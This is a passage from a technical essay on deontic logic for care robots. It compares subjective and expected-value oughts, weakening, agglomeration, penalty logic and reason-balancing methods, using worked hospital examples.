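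Ramírez Abarca and Broersen respond by separating what an agent objectively ought to do, which depends on the facts, from what it subjectively ought to do, which depends on the situations it cannot tell apart. One action is subjectively at least as good as another only if it is at least as good in all of those situations. The agent then has no subjective duty to bet in the first case but has a subjective duty to refrain in the second. In their models, an agent can also always knowingly do whatever it subjectively ought to do.

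This solves the coin puzzles but not the miners puzzle. Blocking A is better than blocking neither shaft if the miners are in A, and worse if they are in B. Neither action is at least as good as the other in both situations, so the agent has no subjective duty to leave both shafts open. Deriving that duty requires knowing how much the actions differ in value and how likely each situation is.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, add a third, belief-based ought, which applies to any result shared by all the actions with the highest expected value. Their example is an anaesthetist whose patient needs urgent surgery. The anaesthetic is deadly unless the patient has fasted for at least eight hours. Because of a mistake in the chart, she believes that he has, but he ate a full meal an hour before he arrived. Suppose that a delay is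 worse than safe surgery but better than death. Objectively, she ought to withhold the anaesthetic. She has no subjective duty either way, because she doesn't know that the chart is right. But she believes with certainty that the patient has fasted, so on the belief-based reading she ought to give it. This explains why she seems blameless even though she caused his death.

The logic also allows her to change her mind. She gave the meal a probability of 0, and ordinary probability theory does not define what she should believe after learning that something with probability 0 is true. The logic therefore uses conditional probabilities as its basic notion, so that she can revise her beliefs and obligations. It does not record whether her beliefs were reasonable. A robot with a badly calibrated sensor could fulfil all its belief-based duties while harming patients, so a designer should also test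 it against the objective ought. Both papers are meant to support such tests by theorem proving, and other researchers have used model checking on the obligations of vehicles.

### Acts beyond duty

Some good acts go beyond what duty requires. In an example Lassiter himself discusses, Adam should visit a friend who has been ill. It would be even better if he also cooked dinner, but he doesn't have to. If Adam ought to do whatever has the highest expected value, he ought to cook. Lowering the threshold for obligation until a visit alone meets it doesn't help, because visiting and cooking has a higher expected value and so meets it too.

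One reply is that "ought" doesn't express strict duty. Nair thinks English speakers mostly use "must" and "have to" for obligations, and "ought" and "should" for what is in some way optimal. Perhaps Adam ought to cook dinner but doesn't have to, just as Mary ought to get her cat vaccinated but doesn't have to. However, "have to" can't just mean meeting a higher threshold on the same scale. If visiting met that threshold, visiting and cooking together would meet it too, and Adam would have to cook.

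A minimum standard works better. Suppose Adam can stay at home (worth 2 points), visit (8), or visit and cook (10), and any option worth at least 5 is acceptable. Under this standard, he has to do whatever all the acceptable options include, and ought to do whatever the best one includes. He has to visit, because both acceptable options include a visit. He ought to cook, because the best option includes it, but he doesn't have to. Since the best option is also acceptable, he ought to do everything he has to do, which fits the evidence about "ought" and "have to". Expected value can therefore leave room for acts beyond duty, but only if the designer also sets a minimum.

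### Rights

Setting obligations by expected value allows a large benefit to one person to outweigh a wrong to another. A care robot would have to reveal a patient's diagnosis against her will if the expected benefit were large enough, but many people think she has a right to confidentiality regardless of the benefit.

One could lower the value of every world in which the robot violates a right. Parent's project on the logic of utilitarian conditional oughts runs from December 2025 to November 2028. According to the FWF, which is funding it, the project will consider adjusting utility for fairness or justice to bring it closer to common-sense morality. It will also compare actual with expected utility, and the consequences of single acts with those of general rules.

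Such an adjustment can make violations of rights rarer but cannot rule them out. If the penalty for revealing the diagnosis is 100 points, the robot will still reveal it for a benefit of 101. An infinite penalty would prevent this, but it would make the robot useless, because almost every act carries some small risk of revealing private information and would therefore have an expected value of minus infinity. The robot could no longer prefer an act with a one-in-a-million risk to one with a 50 per cent risk.

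Alternatively, the robot could exclude acts that violate rights and choose the remaining act with the highest expected value. It would also need a rule for acts that *might* violate a right, such as a limit on the probability of a violation, and expected value can't supply that limit. The objection is therefore right that expected value isn't enough to protect rights, but it can be combined with rules that protect them.

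### Does "ought" contain a decision theory?

Some philosophers object that a theory of meaning should not settle how people ought to make decisions. A cautious engineer might think that people ought always to avoid the worst possible outcome, however unlikely it is. Even if you disagree with her, she is using the word "ought" correctly, but she would be misusing it if it simply meant "has a high expected value".

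Nair discusses a similar demand, that a deontic logic should be compatible with every serious ethical theory. He rejects it because he regards logic as a very abstract theory of reality that must be judged against all the evidence, including moral arguments. As a compromise, he suggests that anyone who wants to reserve the word "logic" for neutral systems can call the others formal systems, which will still be worth studying.

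The objection is strong as a claim about English, because Schwarz's repair of the best-worlds semantics also works with scores from a rule other than expected value.

The care robot's choice depends on its decision rule. If it chooses the option with the better worst result, it tells the nurse, because telling yields at least 5 and silence could yield 0. If it chooses the option with the better best result, it stays silent, because silence could yield 10 and telling at most 8. If it maximises expected value, its choice depends on whether q is above 5/7. Cignarale accepts that expectation is only one possible attitude to these values and leaves the others to future work. A designer must choose a rule, but can keep it separate from the rest of the logic so that the hospital can see which rule the robot follows and replace it without rewriting the norms.

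## Choosing which inferences to allow

An axiom lets a machine draw conclusions that nobody has written down. If a logic includes weakening, a care robot whose only given norm is to remind a patient also has a duty to remind her or tell the nurse, a duty to remind her or play chess, and so on without end. Before adopting a logic, a designer should check what each axiom would make the robot conclude.

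SDLD's best-world degrees, the fuzzy obligation operator and expected value allow different inferences. Expected value needs a test for when p ought to be the case. Blumberg and Hawthorne give a simple one in *Inheritance*, in which p passes if its average value exceeds that of ¬p. If the robot's four outcomes are equally likely, p passes exactly when its average is above 5.75, the average of all four, so reminding the patient (9) and telling the nurse (6.5) pass and keeping quiet (5) fails.

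### Weakening

Weakening allows the inference from Op to Oq whenever p entails q, for example from Op to O(p ∨ q). In a graded logic, it requires q to be at least as obligatory as p.

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross (not W. D. Ross) raised a problem for weakening in 1941. Suppose you ought to post a letter. By weakening, you ought to post it or burn it, and you can fulfil this second duty by burning the letter.

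The problem gets worse with degrees. In SDLD, the duty to remind the patient has degree 0.5. "Remind her or tell the nurse" is false only in w4, the worst outcome, so O(r ∨ t) = 1. A robot that worked through its duties from the highest degree down would start with "remind her or tell the nurse", and could fulfil it by telling the nurse. It would then move on to the duty to remind the patient, fulfil that too, and end up in w2 with 8 points instead of w1 with 10.

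The 1 correctly measures loss, because a robot that does neither ends up with the worst outcome, but it does not measure how good it is to fulfil the duty. An SDLD robot should therefore pick the best available outcome first, since that outcome fulfils every duty of positive degree, and use the degrees only when it has to give something up. Łukasiewicz's fuzzy operator gives the same two numbers. Gödel's gives 0 for reminding, 0 for telling and 1 for doing at least one of them.

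Many logicians keep the weakening rule and explain the puzzle away. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Føllesdal and Hilpinen blamed the puzzle on an elementary confusion. Castañeda pointed out that nobody who knows you ought to post the letter would merely tell you to post it or burn it. Castañeda's reply suggests that robots reporting their duties to staff should report the most specific duty and leave out everything that follows from it.

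But people also hear "post it or burn it" as leaving the choice to them. A designer might want the logic to reflect this, so that permission to do one thing or another implies permission to do each. This rule is dangerous when combined with weakening. If the robot ought to remind the patient, then by weakening it ought to remind her or knock her over. Whatever is obligatory is permissible, so the robot is permitted to remind her or knock her over, and by the new rule it is permitted to knock her over.

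Expected value does not support weakening. The average falls from 9 for reminding her to 7.67 for reminding her or telling the nurse, though the weaker claim still passes. But "remind her and don't tell the nurse" passes with 10, while "don't tell the nurse", which follows from it, fails with 5.

Whether expected value also blocks Ross's inference depends on the probabilities. Suppose the robot has the arm again and could knock the patient over, an outcome worth −90. If all five outcomes are equally likely, "remind her or knock her over" averages (10 + 8 − 90)/3 = −24. The remaining outcomes, w3 and w4, average 2.5, so the disjunction fails and the inference is blocked. But a well-built robot will hardly ever knock anyone over. If the chance of that is below about 3.4 per cent and the other four outcomes share the rest equally, the disjunction passes and expected value no longer blocks the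 inference.

### Professor Procrastinate and the Good Samaritan

Blumberg and Hawthorne discuss a well-known case against weakening. Professor Procrastinate is the only fully qualified reviewer for a book, but if he accepts the invitation, he will very probably never write the review, which would be the worst result. If he declines, someone less qualified but more reliable will write it. Many people think, as actualists do about the wedding guest, that he ought to accept and write the review, but that it is false that he ought to accept. Comparing the options' expected values gives both judgements.

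On the other hand, "he has to accept and write, but he doesn't have to accept" sounds terrible. If weakening fails, the sentence should be true and acceptable to say. Defenders of best-worlds semantics can explain why it isn't, and they try to explain the first pair of judgements by a shift in context. Perhaps, when we ask whether he ought to accept, we ignore the possibility that he will write the review, because it is unlikely.

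Blumberg and Hawthorne answer with a second version, in which the professor will quite probably write the review, but failing to write it would cause a crisis that closes several universities. If a written review is worth 10 points, declining 6 and the crisis −1,000, and he is 95 per cent reliable, accepting has an expected value of 9.5 − 50 = −40.5. Accepting is therefore still worse than declining, even though the good outcome is too likely to ignore. Their own solution treats weakening as valid only when certain background assumptions of the sentences are met.

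Giving up weakening creates a practical problem for a robot with separate modules. Suppose its planner derives that it ought to remind the patient without telling the nurse. Without weakening, the module that sends messages cannot infer that it ought not to tell the nurse. Using expected value, it would even infer that it ought to tell the nurse, because doing so passes the test.

The Good Samaritan paradox seems to be another objection to weakening. If Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed, then it ought to be the case both that Smith has been robbed and that Jones helps him. By weakening, it ought to be the case that Smith has been robbed. Likewise, if the robot ought to remind a patient who has missed her dose, it seems that she ought to have missed it.

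This puzzle is less serious, because it depends on leaving out the best outcome. If we add a world in which the patient took her pill on time, worth 12 points, then in SDLD the duty to bring about "she missed her dose and the robot reminds her" has degree 0, since the best world contains no missed dose. The robot still has a conditional duty to remind her given that she missed it. This supports Castañeda and Tomberlin's view that the puzzle is really about conditional obligation.

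Without the added world, the patient has missed her dose in every listed outcome, so SDLD and both fuzzy operators make it obligatory to degree 1 that she missed it. Necessitation likewise makes logical truths obligatory. The expected-value approach gives no verdict in either case, because the claim is false in no world and so there is no average to compare. The simplest remedy is to have the robot discard any duty whose content is true in every available outcome.

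### Agglomeration and axiom K

Agglomeration, the inference from Op and Oq to O(p ∧ q), holds exactly in SDLD because a conjunction gets the smaller of its two conjuncts' degrees. In the work of Gustafsson and colleagues, it fails only in the version with a separate scale for each incommensurable value.

Under expected value, two obligations do not always imply an obligation to satisfy both. The robot ought to tell the nurse, because the outcomes in which it does so average 6.5 and the others average 5. It also ought to do exactly one of the two actions, because the outcomes in which it does so, w1 and w3, average 7.5 and the others average 4. But it is not the case that the robot ought to tell the nurse and do nothing else, because that happens only in w3, which is worth 5, while the other three outcomes average 6.

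Axiom K fails too. "If you do exactly one of the two, don't tell the nurse" is false only in w3, which has a value of 5, and the worlds where it is true average 6, so it counts as a duty. By K, this duty and "do exactly one of the two" would together imply that the robot ought not to tell the nurse. But the worlds where the robot keeps quiet average 5, and those where it tells the nurse average 6.5. A program that calculated some duties from averages and derived others by K could therefore derive a duty to make the worse choice.

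Boylan (2023), in *Putting oughts together*, defends agglomeration for duties that one can fulfil together. In one of his cases, Alice has a headache and asks Billy whether she should take both Advil and Aleve. He says no, because the combination is unsafe. If he then tells her to take the Advil, he is committed to saying she should not take the Aleve. Agglomeration explains why, because it implies that if she should take each, she should take both, which he has denied.

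In another case, pie and cannoli are equally good and better than cheesecake, but having more than one dessert will make you ill. Boylan thinks it is true that you ought to have pie *or* cannoli, but false that you ought to have pie and false that you ought to have cannoli. SDLD gives this result. The best world without pie is as good as the best world with it, so the duty to have pie has degree 0, and the same goes for cannoli. The duty to have pie or cannoli has a positive degree, since without either you can do no better than cheesecake.

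Expected value gives a different result. Suppose pie or cannoli alone is worth 10 and cheesecake 7, and you will almost certainly order one dessert, with each equally likely. Having pie then averages about 10, and not having pie averages about 8.5. So you ought to have pie and, by the same calculation, you ought to have cannoli.

Boylan also replies to two apparent counterexamples. In Frank Jackson's, Attila and Genghis are driving their chariots at each other. They will crash if neither swerves and crash even harder if both do, and in fact neither will swerve. Jackson thinks that each ought to swerve but denies that both ought to. Boylan answers that one premise is about what Attila ought to bring about and the other is about what Genghis ought to bring about. For two hospital robots in a narrow corridor, this means recording which robot has each duty and agglomerating only duties that belong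 to the same robot.

In the second, a friend tells you that on your layover in Paris you should see the Centre Pompidou, the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, but you shouldn't see all three, because you would miss your flight. Boylan says the recommendations are prima facie and only the warning takes everything into account. As evidence, he notes that you can still sensibly ask which ones you should *actually* see. A program that mixes the two kinds of "should" in one inference will give travelers advice that makes them late for their flights.

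These replies do not help expected value, because "tell the nurse" and "do exactly one of the two" concern the same robot, and the averages take everything into account. So one has to give up either agglomeration or the averages test. Cariani (2016), in *Consequence and Contrast in Deontic Semantics*, argues that actualists who give up agglomeration must also give up other inferences they should want to keep. His result concerns actualism, but the averages test has a similar problem, since it also invalidates K and weakening.

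Boylan himself rejects agglomeration for "should" in the sense of expectation. Suppose each of 26 office workers is off sick about one day a month. Each of them should be in today, but it is not true that they should all be in. With 21 working days a month and independent absences, everyone is in on only about 28 per cent of days. A robot that stores "Anna should be awake by eight" as an expectation must not combine it with other expectations as if they were duties.

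### Two ways to rule out conflicts

Axiom D, Op → ¬O¬p, prevents a robot from having two opposed duties. When duties have degrees, the axiom's effect depends on how the logic defines negation. In Gödel's logic, ¬O¬p is 0 whenever O¬p is above 0, so the axiom is fully true only if at least one of the two duties has degree 0. In Łukasiewicz's logic, ¬O¬p is 1 minus the degree of O¬p, so the axiom requires only that the two degrees add up to at most 1.

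With the hospital's earlier degrees of 0.8 for reminding the patient and 0.3 for letting her sleep, the axiom is completely false in Gödel's logic. In Łukasiewicz's logic, it is true to degree 1 − 0.8 + (1 − 0.3) = 0.9, and lowering either degree by 0.1 would make it fully true.

In classical logic, D (Op → ¬O¬p) is equivalent to ¬(Op ∧ O¬p). In Łukasiewicz's logic, this equivalence holds only if ∧ is the strong conjunction, which adds together the amounts by which each part falls short of full truth. If Op has degree 0.6 and O¬p has degree 0.4, D is fully true, but ¬(Op ∧ O¬p) is only 0.6 true when ∧ takes the smaller value. A designer who copies ¬(Op ∧ O¬p) from a textbook may therefore get a stricter axiom than intended.

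SDLD satisfies the strict form, and so does Gödel's fuzzy operator, provided that at least one world is fully ideal. Łukasiewicz's operator satisfies the strict form for claims that are either true or false and the lenient form for vague ones. The lenient form is reasonable for vague claims. If a patient's room is ideally lukewarm, and a lukewarm room counts as warm to degree 0.6, then "the room ought to be warm" is true to at most degree 0.6 and "the room ought not to be warm" is true to at most degree 0.4.

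On expected value, p and ¬p can never both pass, since each would need a higher average than the other, but two incompatible plans can. "Remind her and don't tell the nurse" averages 10 against 4.33 for its negation, and "remind her and tell the nurse" averages 8 against 5. In SDL, weakening would turn these into O¬t and Ot, which D excludes together. Without weakening, that step is blocked, so D doesn't rule out the conflicting obligations.

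Some designers want to represent opposed duties. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) proposes a format for machine-readable norms in which opposed duties conflict without contradicting each other, so it cannot use axiom D. But deleting D is not enough. Let k mean that the robot knocks the patient over, and take the hospital's 0.8 and 0.3:

1. O(r) is 0.8 and O(¬r) is 0.3.
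2. By weakening, O(r ∨ k) is at least 0.8.
3. By agglomeration, O((r ∨ k) ∧ ¬r) is at least 0.3.
4. That conjunction entails k, so by weakening O(k) is at least 0.3.

Logicians call this deontic explosion. Using degrees limits the problem, because each unwanted duty is guaranteed only the degree of the weaker of the two conflicting duties. But a degree of 0.3 is still too high for a duty to knock a patient over.

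Carmo and Jones's conditions, as Kjos-Hanssen lists them, forbid impossible obligations and allow agglomeration only for obligations that can be fulfilled together. That restriction would not block this derivation, since a robot can fulfil both r ∨ k and ¬r by knocking the patient over. A designer who wants to allow opposed duties therefore has to restrict weakening, restrict agglomeration further, or change how the underlying logic handles contradiction.

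### Comparing the goodness of propositions

A designer may also want the robot to reason about which of two things is better. Fermüller lists three principles from the literature. If p is at least as good as q, then:

- **Contraposition:** ¬q is at least as good as ¬p.
- **Conjunction:** "p and q" is exactly as good as q.
- **Disjunction:** "p or q" is at most as good as p and at least as good as q.

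One can compare propositions by their best worlds or by their averages. Neither method validates contraposition, the inference from "p is at least as good as q" to "not q is at least as good as not p". Let p be "remind her and don't tell the nurse", which is true only in w1, and let q be "remind her". Their best worlds are equally good, and their averages are 10 and 9, so p is at least as good as q on both measures. By contraposition, not reminding her would be at least as good as not p, and a robot that accepted this would treat a missed reminder as no worse than a small breach of privacy. But not reminding her is worse than not p on both measures, since its best world is worth 5 rather than 8 and its average is 2.5 rather than 4.33.

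The principle is appealing because it holds for probability. If rain is at least as likely as snow, then the absence of snow is at least as likely as the absence of rain. This difference between probability and value supports the claim in *Modality, Scale Structure, and Scalar Reasoning* that words for likelihood and words for value need different scales.

The conjunction principle fails on both measures too. Not telling the nurse is at least as good as not reminding the patient, both by best world (10 and 5) and by average (5 and 2.5). The principle therefore implies that doing neither is exactly as good as not reminding the patient, but doing neither is w4, which is worth 0.

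The disjunction principle holds for best worlds, because the best world for "p or q" is the better of the best world for p and the best world for q. As a result, "remind her or knock her over" is as good as "remind her". For averages, the principle requires that p and q exclude each other, a condition missing from Fermüller's list. "Do exactly one of the two" averages 7.5 and "tell the nurse" averages 6.5, but "do at least one" averages 7.67, more than either. The mediocre outcome w3 belongs to both disjuncts, so it lowers both of their averages, but it counts only once in the disjunction.

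All three principles would hold if the goodness of a compound depended only on the goodness of its parts, as truth does in many-valued logic. "And" would take the smaller value, "or" the larger, and "not" would subtract the value from 1. But then, if two painkillers were each good for Alice, taking both would be rated as good as taking only the less effective one, even though the combination is unsafe.

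Different principles hold if the goodness of p is the truth value of Op, as on Fermüller's approach, and a fuzzy operator supplies that value. Conjunction now holds, because the value of O(p ∧ q) is the smaller of the values of O(p) and O(q). Disjunction fails, because O(r ∨ t) is 1 while O(r) and O(t) are both lower. Contraposition still fails, because "tell the nurse" and "do neither" both have degree 0 but their negations have different degrees. So a designer who identifies goodness with obligation cannot assume that principles that seemed plausible for goodness still hold.

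### Why degrees of obligation are not probabilities

Degrees of obligation and probabilities both run from 0 to 1, and a designer could save a lot of work by using the same mathematics for both, but this causes problems for degrees below 1. Gustafsson and colleagues note that the probability axioms yield the axioms of SDL. If "obligatory" means "has degree 1", then K, necessitation and the ban on obligatory contradictions all follow.

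If degrees of duty were probabilities, the degrees for p and ¬p would add up to 1, so a duty of degree 0.5 to remind the patient would come with an equally strong duty not to remind her. The robot could not distinguish an unopposed moderate duty from two equally strong opposed duties, or from freedom to do either. SDLD distinguishes the moderate duty from the free choice by giving reminding and not reminding degrees of 0.5 and 0 in the first case, and 0 and 0 in the second.

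The robot was never obliged to take any particular one of several equally good corridors, so adding more does not weaken a duty. Yet adding corridors would also lower the degree to which each is obligatory, from 0.5 with two corridors to 0.1 with ten.

Boylan's cases provide a further reason. Twenty claims can each have a probability of 0.95 even though they cannot all be true. If duties worked the same way, a robot could have twenty strong duties but no duty to fulfil them all. Expectations about office workers follow this pattern, but Boylan denies that duties do.

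None of this counts against applying probabilities to norms, as Dellunde and Godo do, or to outcomes, as expected value does.

### Which package to choose

SDLD is the best choice for a robot that must follow a fixed code and explain its duties. It keeps all of SDL's inferences, so different modules can reason from the same norms without contradicting each other. But the designer has to filter out Ross-style duties and cannot represent opposed duties or uncertain outcomes on a single scale.

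A robot needs expected value when it does not know what its actions will lead to, but the averages test is a poor basis for inference. Its failures in the care-robot example all arise because the averages include choices the robot has not yet made. A designer can avoid this by calculating the expected value of each complete option, ranking the options, and deriving duties from the best ones. Schwarz's repair for the miners' puzzle works this way, and weakening, agglomeration and K all hold for the resulting duties. However, someone has to list the options in advance, and weakening brings back Ross's paradox.

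Łukasiewicz's operator suits norms about vague matters such as lateness or warmth, but using it means giving up axiom K. A hospital that can supply only an ordering can use Gödel's operator, though ordinary acts then lose their intermediate degrees.

Some packages use less numerical information than expected value. *Deontic Modals and Probabilities* (Cariani) combines probabilities with a Kratzer-style semantics but uses no numerical values or averages. This would help a designer who has good data on failures but no agreed numerical values for outcomes. However, it cannot calculate when a small risk of a large harm outweighs a likely small benefit. *Rank-Based Decision Theory and Conditional Deontic Logic* (Spohn, 2025) starts from ranking theory, which grades beliefs by ranks instead of probabilities, and modifies an earlier rank-based decision theory to connect it with conditional obligation.

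In the last three rows of the table, the SDLD column compares propositions by their best worlds, the expected-value column by their averages, and the fuzzy columns by the truth values of Op and Oq.

| Principle | SDLD | Expected value (averages test) | Łukasiewicz operator | Gödel operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening | holds | fails | holds | holds |
| Agglomeration | holds | fails | holds if "and" takes the smaller value | holds |
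| K | holds | fails | can fail for vague claims | holds |
| Necessitation | holds | no verdict | holds | holds |
| No conflict, strict: p or ¬p has degree 0 | holds | p and ¬p never both pass | can fail for vague claims | holds |
| No conflict, lenient: degrees add up to at most 1 | holds | does not apply | holds | holds |
| Contraposition | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Conjunction as good as its worse part | fails | fails | holds | holds |
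| Disjunction between its parts | holds | holds if the parts exclude each other | fails | fails |

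## Turning weighted norms and reasons into one ranking

Comparing best worlds or averages requires a value for every outcome, or at least a place in a ranking. A hospital can assign values to four outcomes by hand, but twenty yes-or-no facts produce more than a million outcomes. The hospital usually has a list of norms and some idea of how much each one matters, and a program can calculate the values from these.

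Such a list can represent the care robot's table. It contains the three norms as ordinary formulas, without an O, and gives each a penalty: 5 for breaking r ("remind her"), 2 for breaking r → ¬t ("if you remind her, do not tell the nurse") and 5 for breaking ¬r → t ("if you do not remind her, tell the nurse"). Subtracting the penalties from 10 gives the values in the original table.

| Outcome | Norms it breaks | Sum of penalties | 10 minus the sum | Largest penalty |
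|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | none | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| w2 | r → ¬t | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| w3 | r | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| w4 | r and ¬r → t | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The penalties also rank w2 above w3, an order Parent's rules did not settle, because the penalty is 2 for breaking the confidentiality norm and 5 for breaking the reminder norm. Chisholm's contradiction doesn't arise, because the program never combines the norms to derive new ones. It only checks which formulas are false in each outcome. It can then apply any of the earlier definitions of obligation to the resulting values.

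### Adding the penalties or taking the worst

Adding penalties is the method of penalty logic, which Pinkas introduced and de Saint-Cyr, Lang and Schiex (1994) developed in *Penalty Logic and Its Link with Dempster-Shafer Theory*. A penalty can be any positive number or infinity. An infinite penalty turns a norm into a hard constraint, which no number of ordinary norms can outweigh. But if the robot can't avoid breaking a hard constraint, every available outcome has an infinite penalty and the ranking can't help it choose.

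Possibilistic logic ranks outcomes only by their worst violation. In *A Logic of Graded Possibility and Certainty Coping with Partial Inconsistency*, Lang et al. interpret the weights as lower bounds on how certain or possible a formula is, but a designer can apply the same rule to norms. In the last column of the table, which shows the result, outcomes w3 and w4 tie at 5, so a robot with a broken loudspeaker once again has no reason to tell the nurse.

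Summing the penalties also restores the duty to send John his receipt, which the conflict between the two discount rules cancelled. If the discount rules carry penalties of 4 and 7 and the receipt rule carries 3, the company incurs a penalty of at least 4 whatever it does. Withholding the receipt as well raises the total to 7 if penalties are summed, but leaves it at 4 if only the worst violation counts.

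The difference is even greater with many patients. *Cost-Based Semantics for Querying Inconsistent Weighted Knowledge Bases* (2024) applies penalties to general rules and counts each violation separately. If the rule "remind every patient who has missed a dose" has a penalty of 5, then failing to remind three patients gives a total penalty of 15. A robot that considered only the worst violation would have no reason to remind the other two after failing to remind the first.

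A designer can break the tie between w3 and w4 without summing penalties by raising the penalty for ¬r → t from 5 to 10. The outcomes' largest penalties are then 0, 2, 5 and 10, which puts them in the right order. Divided by 10, the penalties for the three norms are 0.5, 0.2 and 1, the same as SDLD's degrees for these formulas. Under the worst-violation rule, a penalty must measure the whole loss, as an SDLD degree does, whereas in penalty logic it must measure only the *extra* loss from breaking each norm. A designer who used SDLD degrees as penalties and added them up would count the missing reminder twice in w4 and give it −5 points instead of 0.

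The worst-violation rule needs only an ordering of the norms, while addition needs a ratio scale. But addition lets several small violations outweigh a large one, unless the designer picks numbers that prevent this. With penalties of 1, 2 and 4, each penalty is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones, so the sums behave like strict priorities. With 3, 5 and 6, violating the two norms with smaller penalties is worse than violating the one with the largest, though no two sets of violations have the same total.

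### Which values weighted norms can express

*Compilation of Propositional Weighted Bases* describes a list of weighted formulas as a compact encoding of a ranking of all worlds, with ties allowed. It gives each world a penalty equal to the sum of the weights of the formulas that world violates. This raises the question of whether every assignment of values has such an encoding.

Weighted norms can represent any assignment of values to finitely many outcomes. The best value is the starting point, and each worse outcome gets a norm that excludes only that outcome, with its distance from the best value as the penalty. For the robot, these norms are "don't do both" (2), "don't tell the nurse without reminding the patient" (5) and "don't do neither" (10). Each outcome breaks at most one norm, so adding the penalties gives the same answer as taking only the largest. But this just rewrites the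 original table as a list of norms, and with twenty yes-or-no facts, the list could need more than a million of them.

Short norms save space but express less. If every norm concerns a single act, the value of reminding the patient can't depend on whether the robot also tells the nurse. The total value of w1 and w3 would then have to equal that of w2 and w4, since in each pair the robot reminds the patient in exactly one outcome and tells the nurse in exactly one. The actual totals are 15 and 8, so the care robot needs at least one norm that mentions both acts. In general, an effect that arises only when three facts occur together needs a norm that mentions all three.

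Different lists can produce the same values. Suppose the penalties are 10 for not reminding the patient, 5 for not telling the nurse and 7 for doing both. The outcomes have total penalties of 5, 7, 10 and 15. Subtracting these totals from 15 gives 10, 8, 5 and 0 again. But "remind her" now has twice its original penalty, and the list contains an unconditional norm to tell the nurse. The hospital never adopted that norm, and even the ideal outcome breaks it. We therefore can't infer from the values how important each norm is. A robot that has to explain its choices needs to keep the hospital's own list.

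### When three documents state the same norm

Suppose three hospital policies state the confidentiality norm as "if you remind her, don't tell the nurse", "if you tell the nurse, don't remind her" and "don't do both". These are logically equivalent, and each has a penalty of 2. Outcome w2 now has a total penalty of 6 and a value of 4, which puts it below w3. If an automatic message is going to inform the nurse anyway, the robot will refuse to remind the patient, only because the same norm is counted three times.

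De Saint-Cyr and colleagues explain that the definition of penalty logic lets one replace repeated copies of a formula with a single copy whose penalty is their sum. Adding the penalties makes sense if three independent authorities each contribute a share of the norm's importance, but not if three documents state the norm and two of them merely repeat the third. A program can detect equivalent norms, but someone has to decide whether their penalties should be added.

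Partial overlap between norms is harder to detect. A rule against sharing medical data and a rule against telling the nurse about missed doses are not equivalent, yet a single message can break both. Splitting one norm into two has a similar effect. If "remind her and record the reminder" is one norm with a penalty of 5, doing neither incurs a penalty of 5. If it is split into two norms with penalties of 5 each, the total is 10. None of this affects the worst-violation rule, because repeating a norm doesn't change the largest penalty.

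### Weighing reasons for and against an act

Many considerations are hard to state as norms that an outcome obeys or breaks. A patient's tiredness counts against waking her, but nobody violates a rule by waking a tired patient for an urgent reason. Philosophers usually picture such cases as a balance, with the reasons for an act in one pan and the reasons against it in the other.

Knoks and van der Torre (2023), in *Reason-Based Detachment*, turn this image into a kind of inference. Their definitions are simple:

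- A **reason** is a triple (x, y, v). The fact x counts for the act y if v is + and against it if v is −.
- A **context** is a finite set of reasons together with the act in question.
- A **balancing operation** gives every context it covers exactly one verdict: + (the act ought to be done), − (it ought not to be done) or 0 (it is optional).

The Decisive Reason operation reaches a verdict by comparing the strength of reasons, without needing numbers. It returns + if some reason for the act is stronger than every reason against it. Another operation, Default Negative, returns − unless there are more reasons for the act than against it. This bias against acting would suit a robot deciding whether to enter a patient's bathroom.

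*A Principle-based Analysis for Numerical Balancing* (Knoks, Shao and colleagues, 2024) gives each reason a positive weight in each context and defines six ways to combine these weights. Suppose the robot is deciding whether to wake a patient for her pill. The pill is due (weight 7) and her daughter has asked the robot to wake her (weight 2), but she needs sleep (weight 4) and her roommate would wake up too (weight 4).

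| Method | For | Against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the weights | 9 | 8 | wake her |
| Multiply the weights | 14 | 16 | do not wake her |
| Compare only the strongest reasons | 7 | 4 | wake her |
| Add only weights above a threshold, here 2 | 7 | 8 | do not wake her |
| Relative satisficing: one side must be more than twice as heavy | 9 | 8 | optional |
| Absolute satisficing: the reasons for must exceed 100 | 9 | ignored | do not wake her |

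The same four numbers can produce all three verdicts, depending on the method, so the method needs as much justification as the weights. The 100 in the last row comes from an example by the philosopher Chris Tucker. On a scale where ordinary reasons weigh less than 10, it would prohibit almost everything. If a designer lowered it to 8, the verdict would be that the robot ought to wake the patient.

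To compare the methods, Knoks and colleagues test them against general principles. The results below assume that a reason has the same weight in every context:

- **Polarity monotony:** if an act ought to be done, another reason for it doesn't change that, and likewise for acts that ought not to be done. Only multiplication fails.
- **Commensurate removal:** removing two equally heavy reasons, one for and one against, doesn't change the verdict. This holds for adding, multiplying and adding above a threshold.
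- **Sensitivity:** when the verdict is "optional", any new reason tips the balance. This holds for adding, and trivially for absolute satisficing, which never returns "optional".
- **Union monotony:** if two sets of reasons give the same verdict, so does their union. This holds only for comparing the strongest reasons.

Multiplication is a bad way to combine weights if they can be below 1. Adding a reason of weight 0.5 for waking the patient would halve the combined weight of the reasons for doing so. Even if it were the only reason on either side, it would count against waking the patient, because the product of no weights is 1 by convention.

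Adding weights sometimes gives the right result by violating union monotony. Suppose the day nurse and the night nurse each list reasons for and against waking the same patient. Both lists include her pill as a reason to wake her, with a weight of 5, and one reason against, with a weight of 4. The day nurse's reason against is the patient's need for sleep, and the night nurse's is the patient's roommate. The reasons on each list favour waking her by 5 to 4, but the combined reasons oppose it by 8 to 5, because the pill counts only once.

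A further principle, neutrality, requires the verdict to reverse when every reason for an act becomes a reason against it and vice versa. Absolute satisficing violates this principle even if each fact weighs the same on both sides, although Knoks and colleagues state that all six methods satisfy it under that condition. If the only reason bearing on an act is a reason of weight 50 for it, the total falls short of the threshold of 100 and the act is forbidden. The act is still forbidden if that reason counts against it instead.

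These methods judge one act at a time, but whether the care robot should tell the nurse depends on whether it reminds the patient. The robot should therefore compare complete options, such as "remind the patient and don't tell the nurse", as it would when using expected value.

### Reasons that permit and reasons that require

A simple balance also uses the same comparison of weights to decide both what is permitted and what is required. In the earlier example, Adam has to visit his sick friend but doesn't have to cook dinner for him. Suppose the benefit of the dinner weighs 4 and Adam's tiredness is the only reason against cooking. If his tiredness weighs 3, he has to cook. If it weighs 5, he is forbidden to cook. Cooking is optional only if the two weights are exactly equal, which is absurd.

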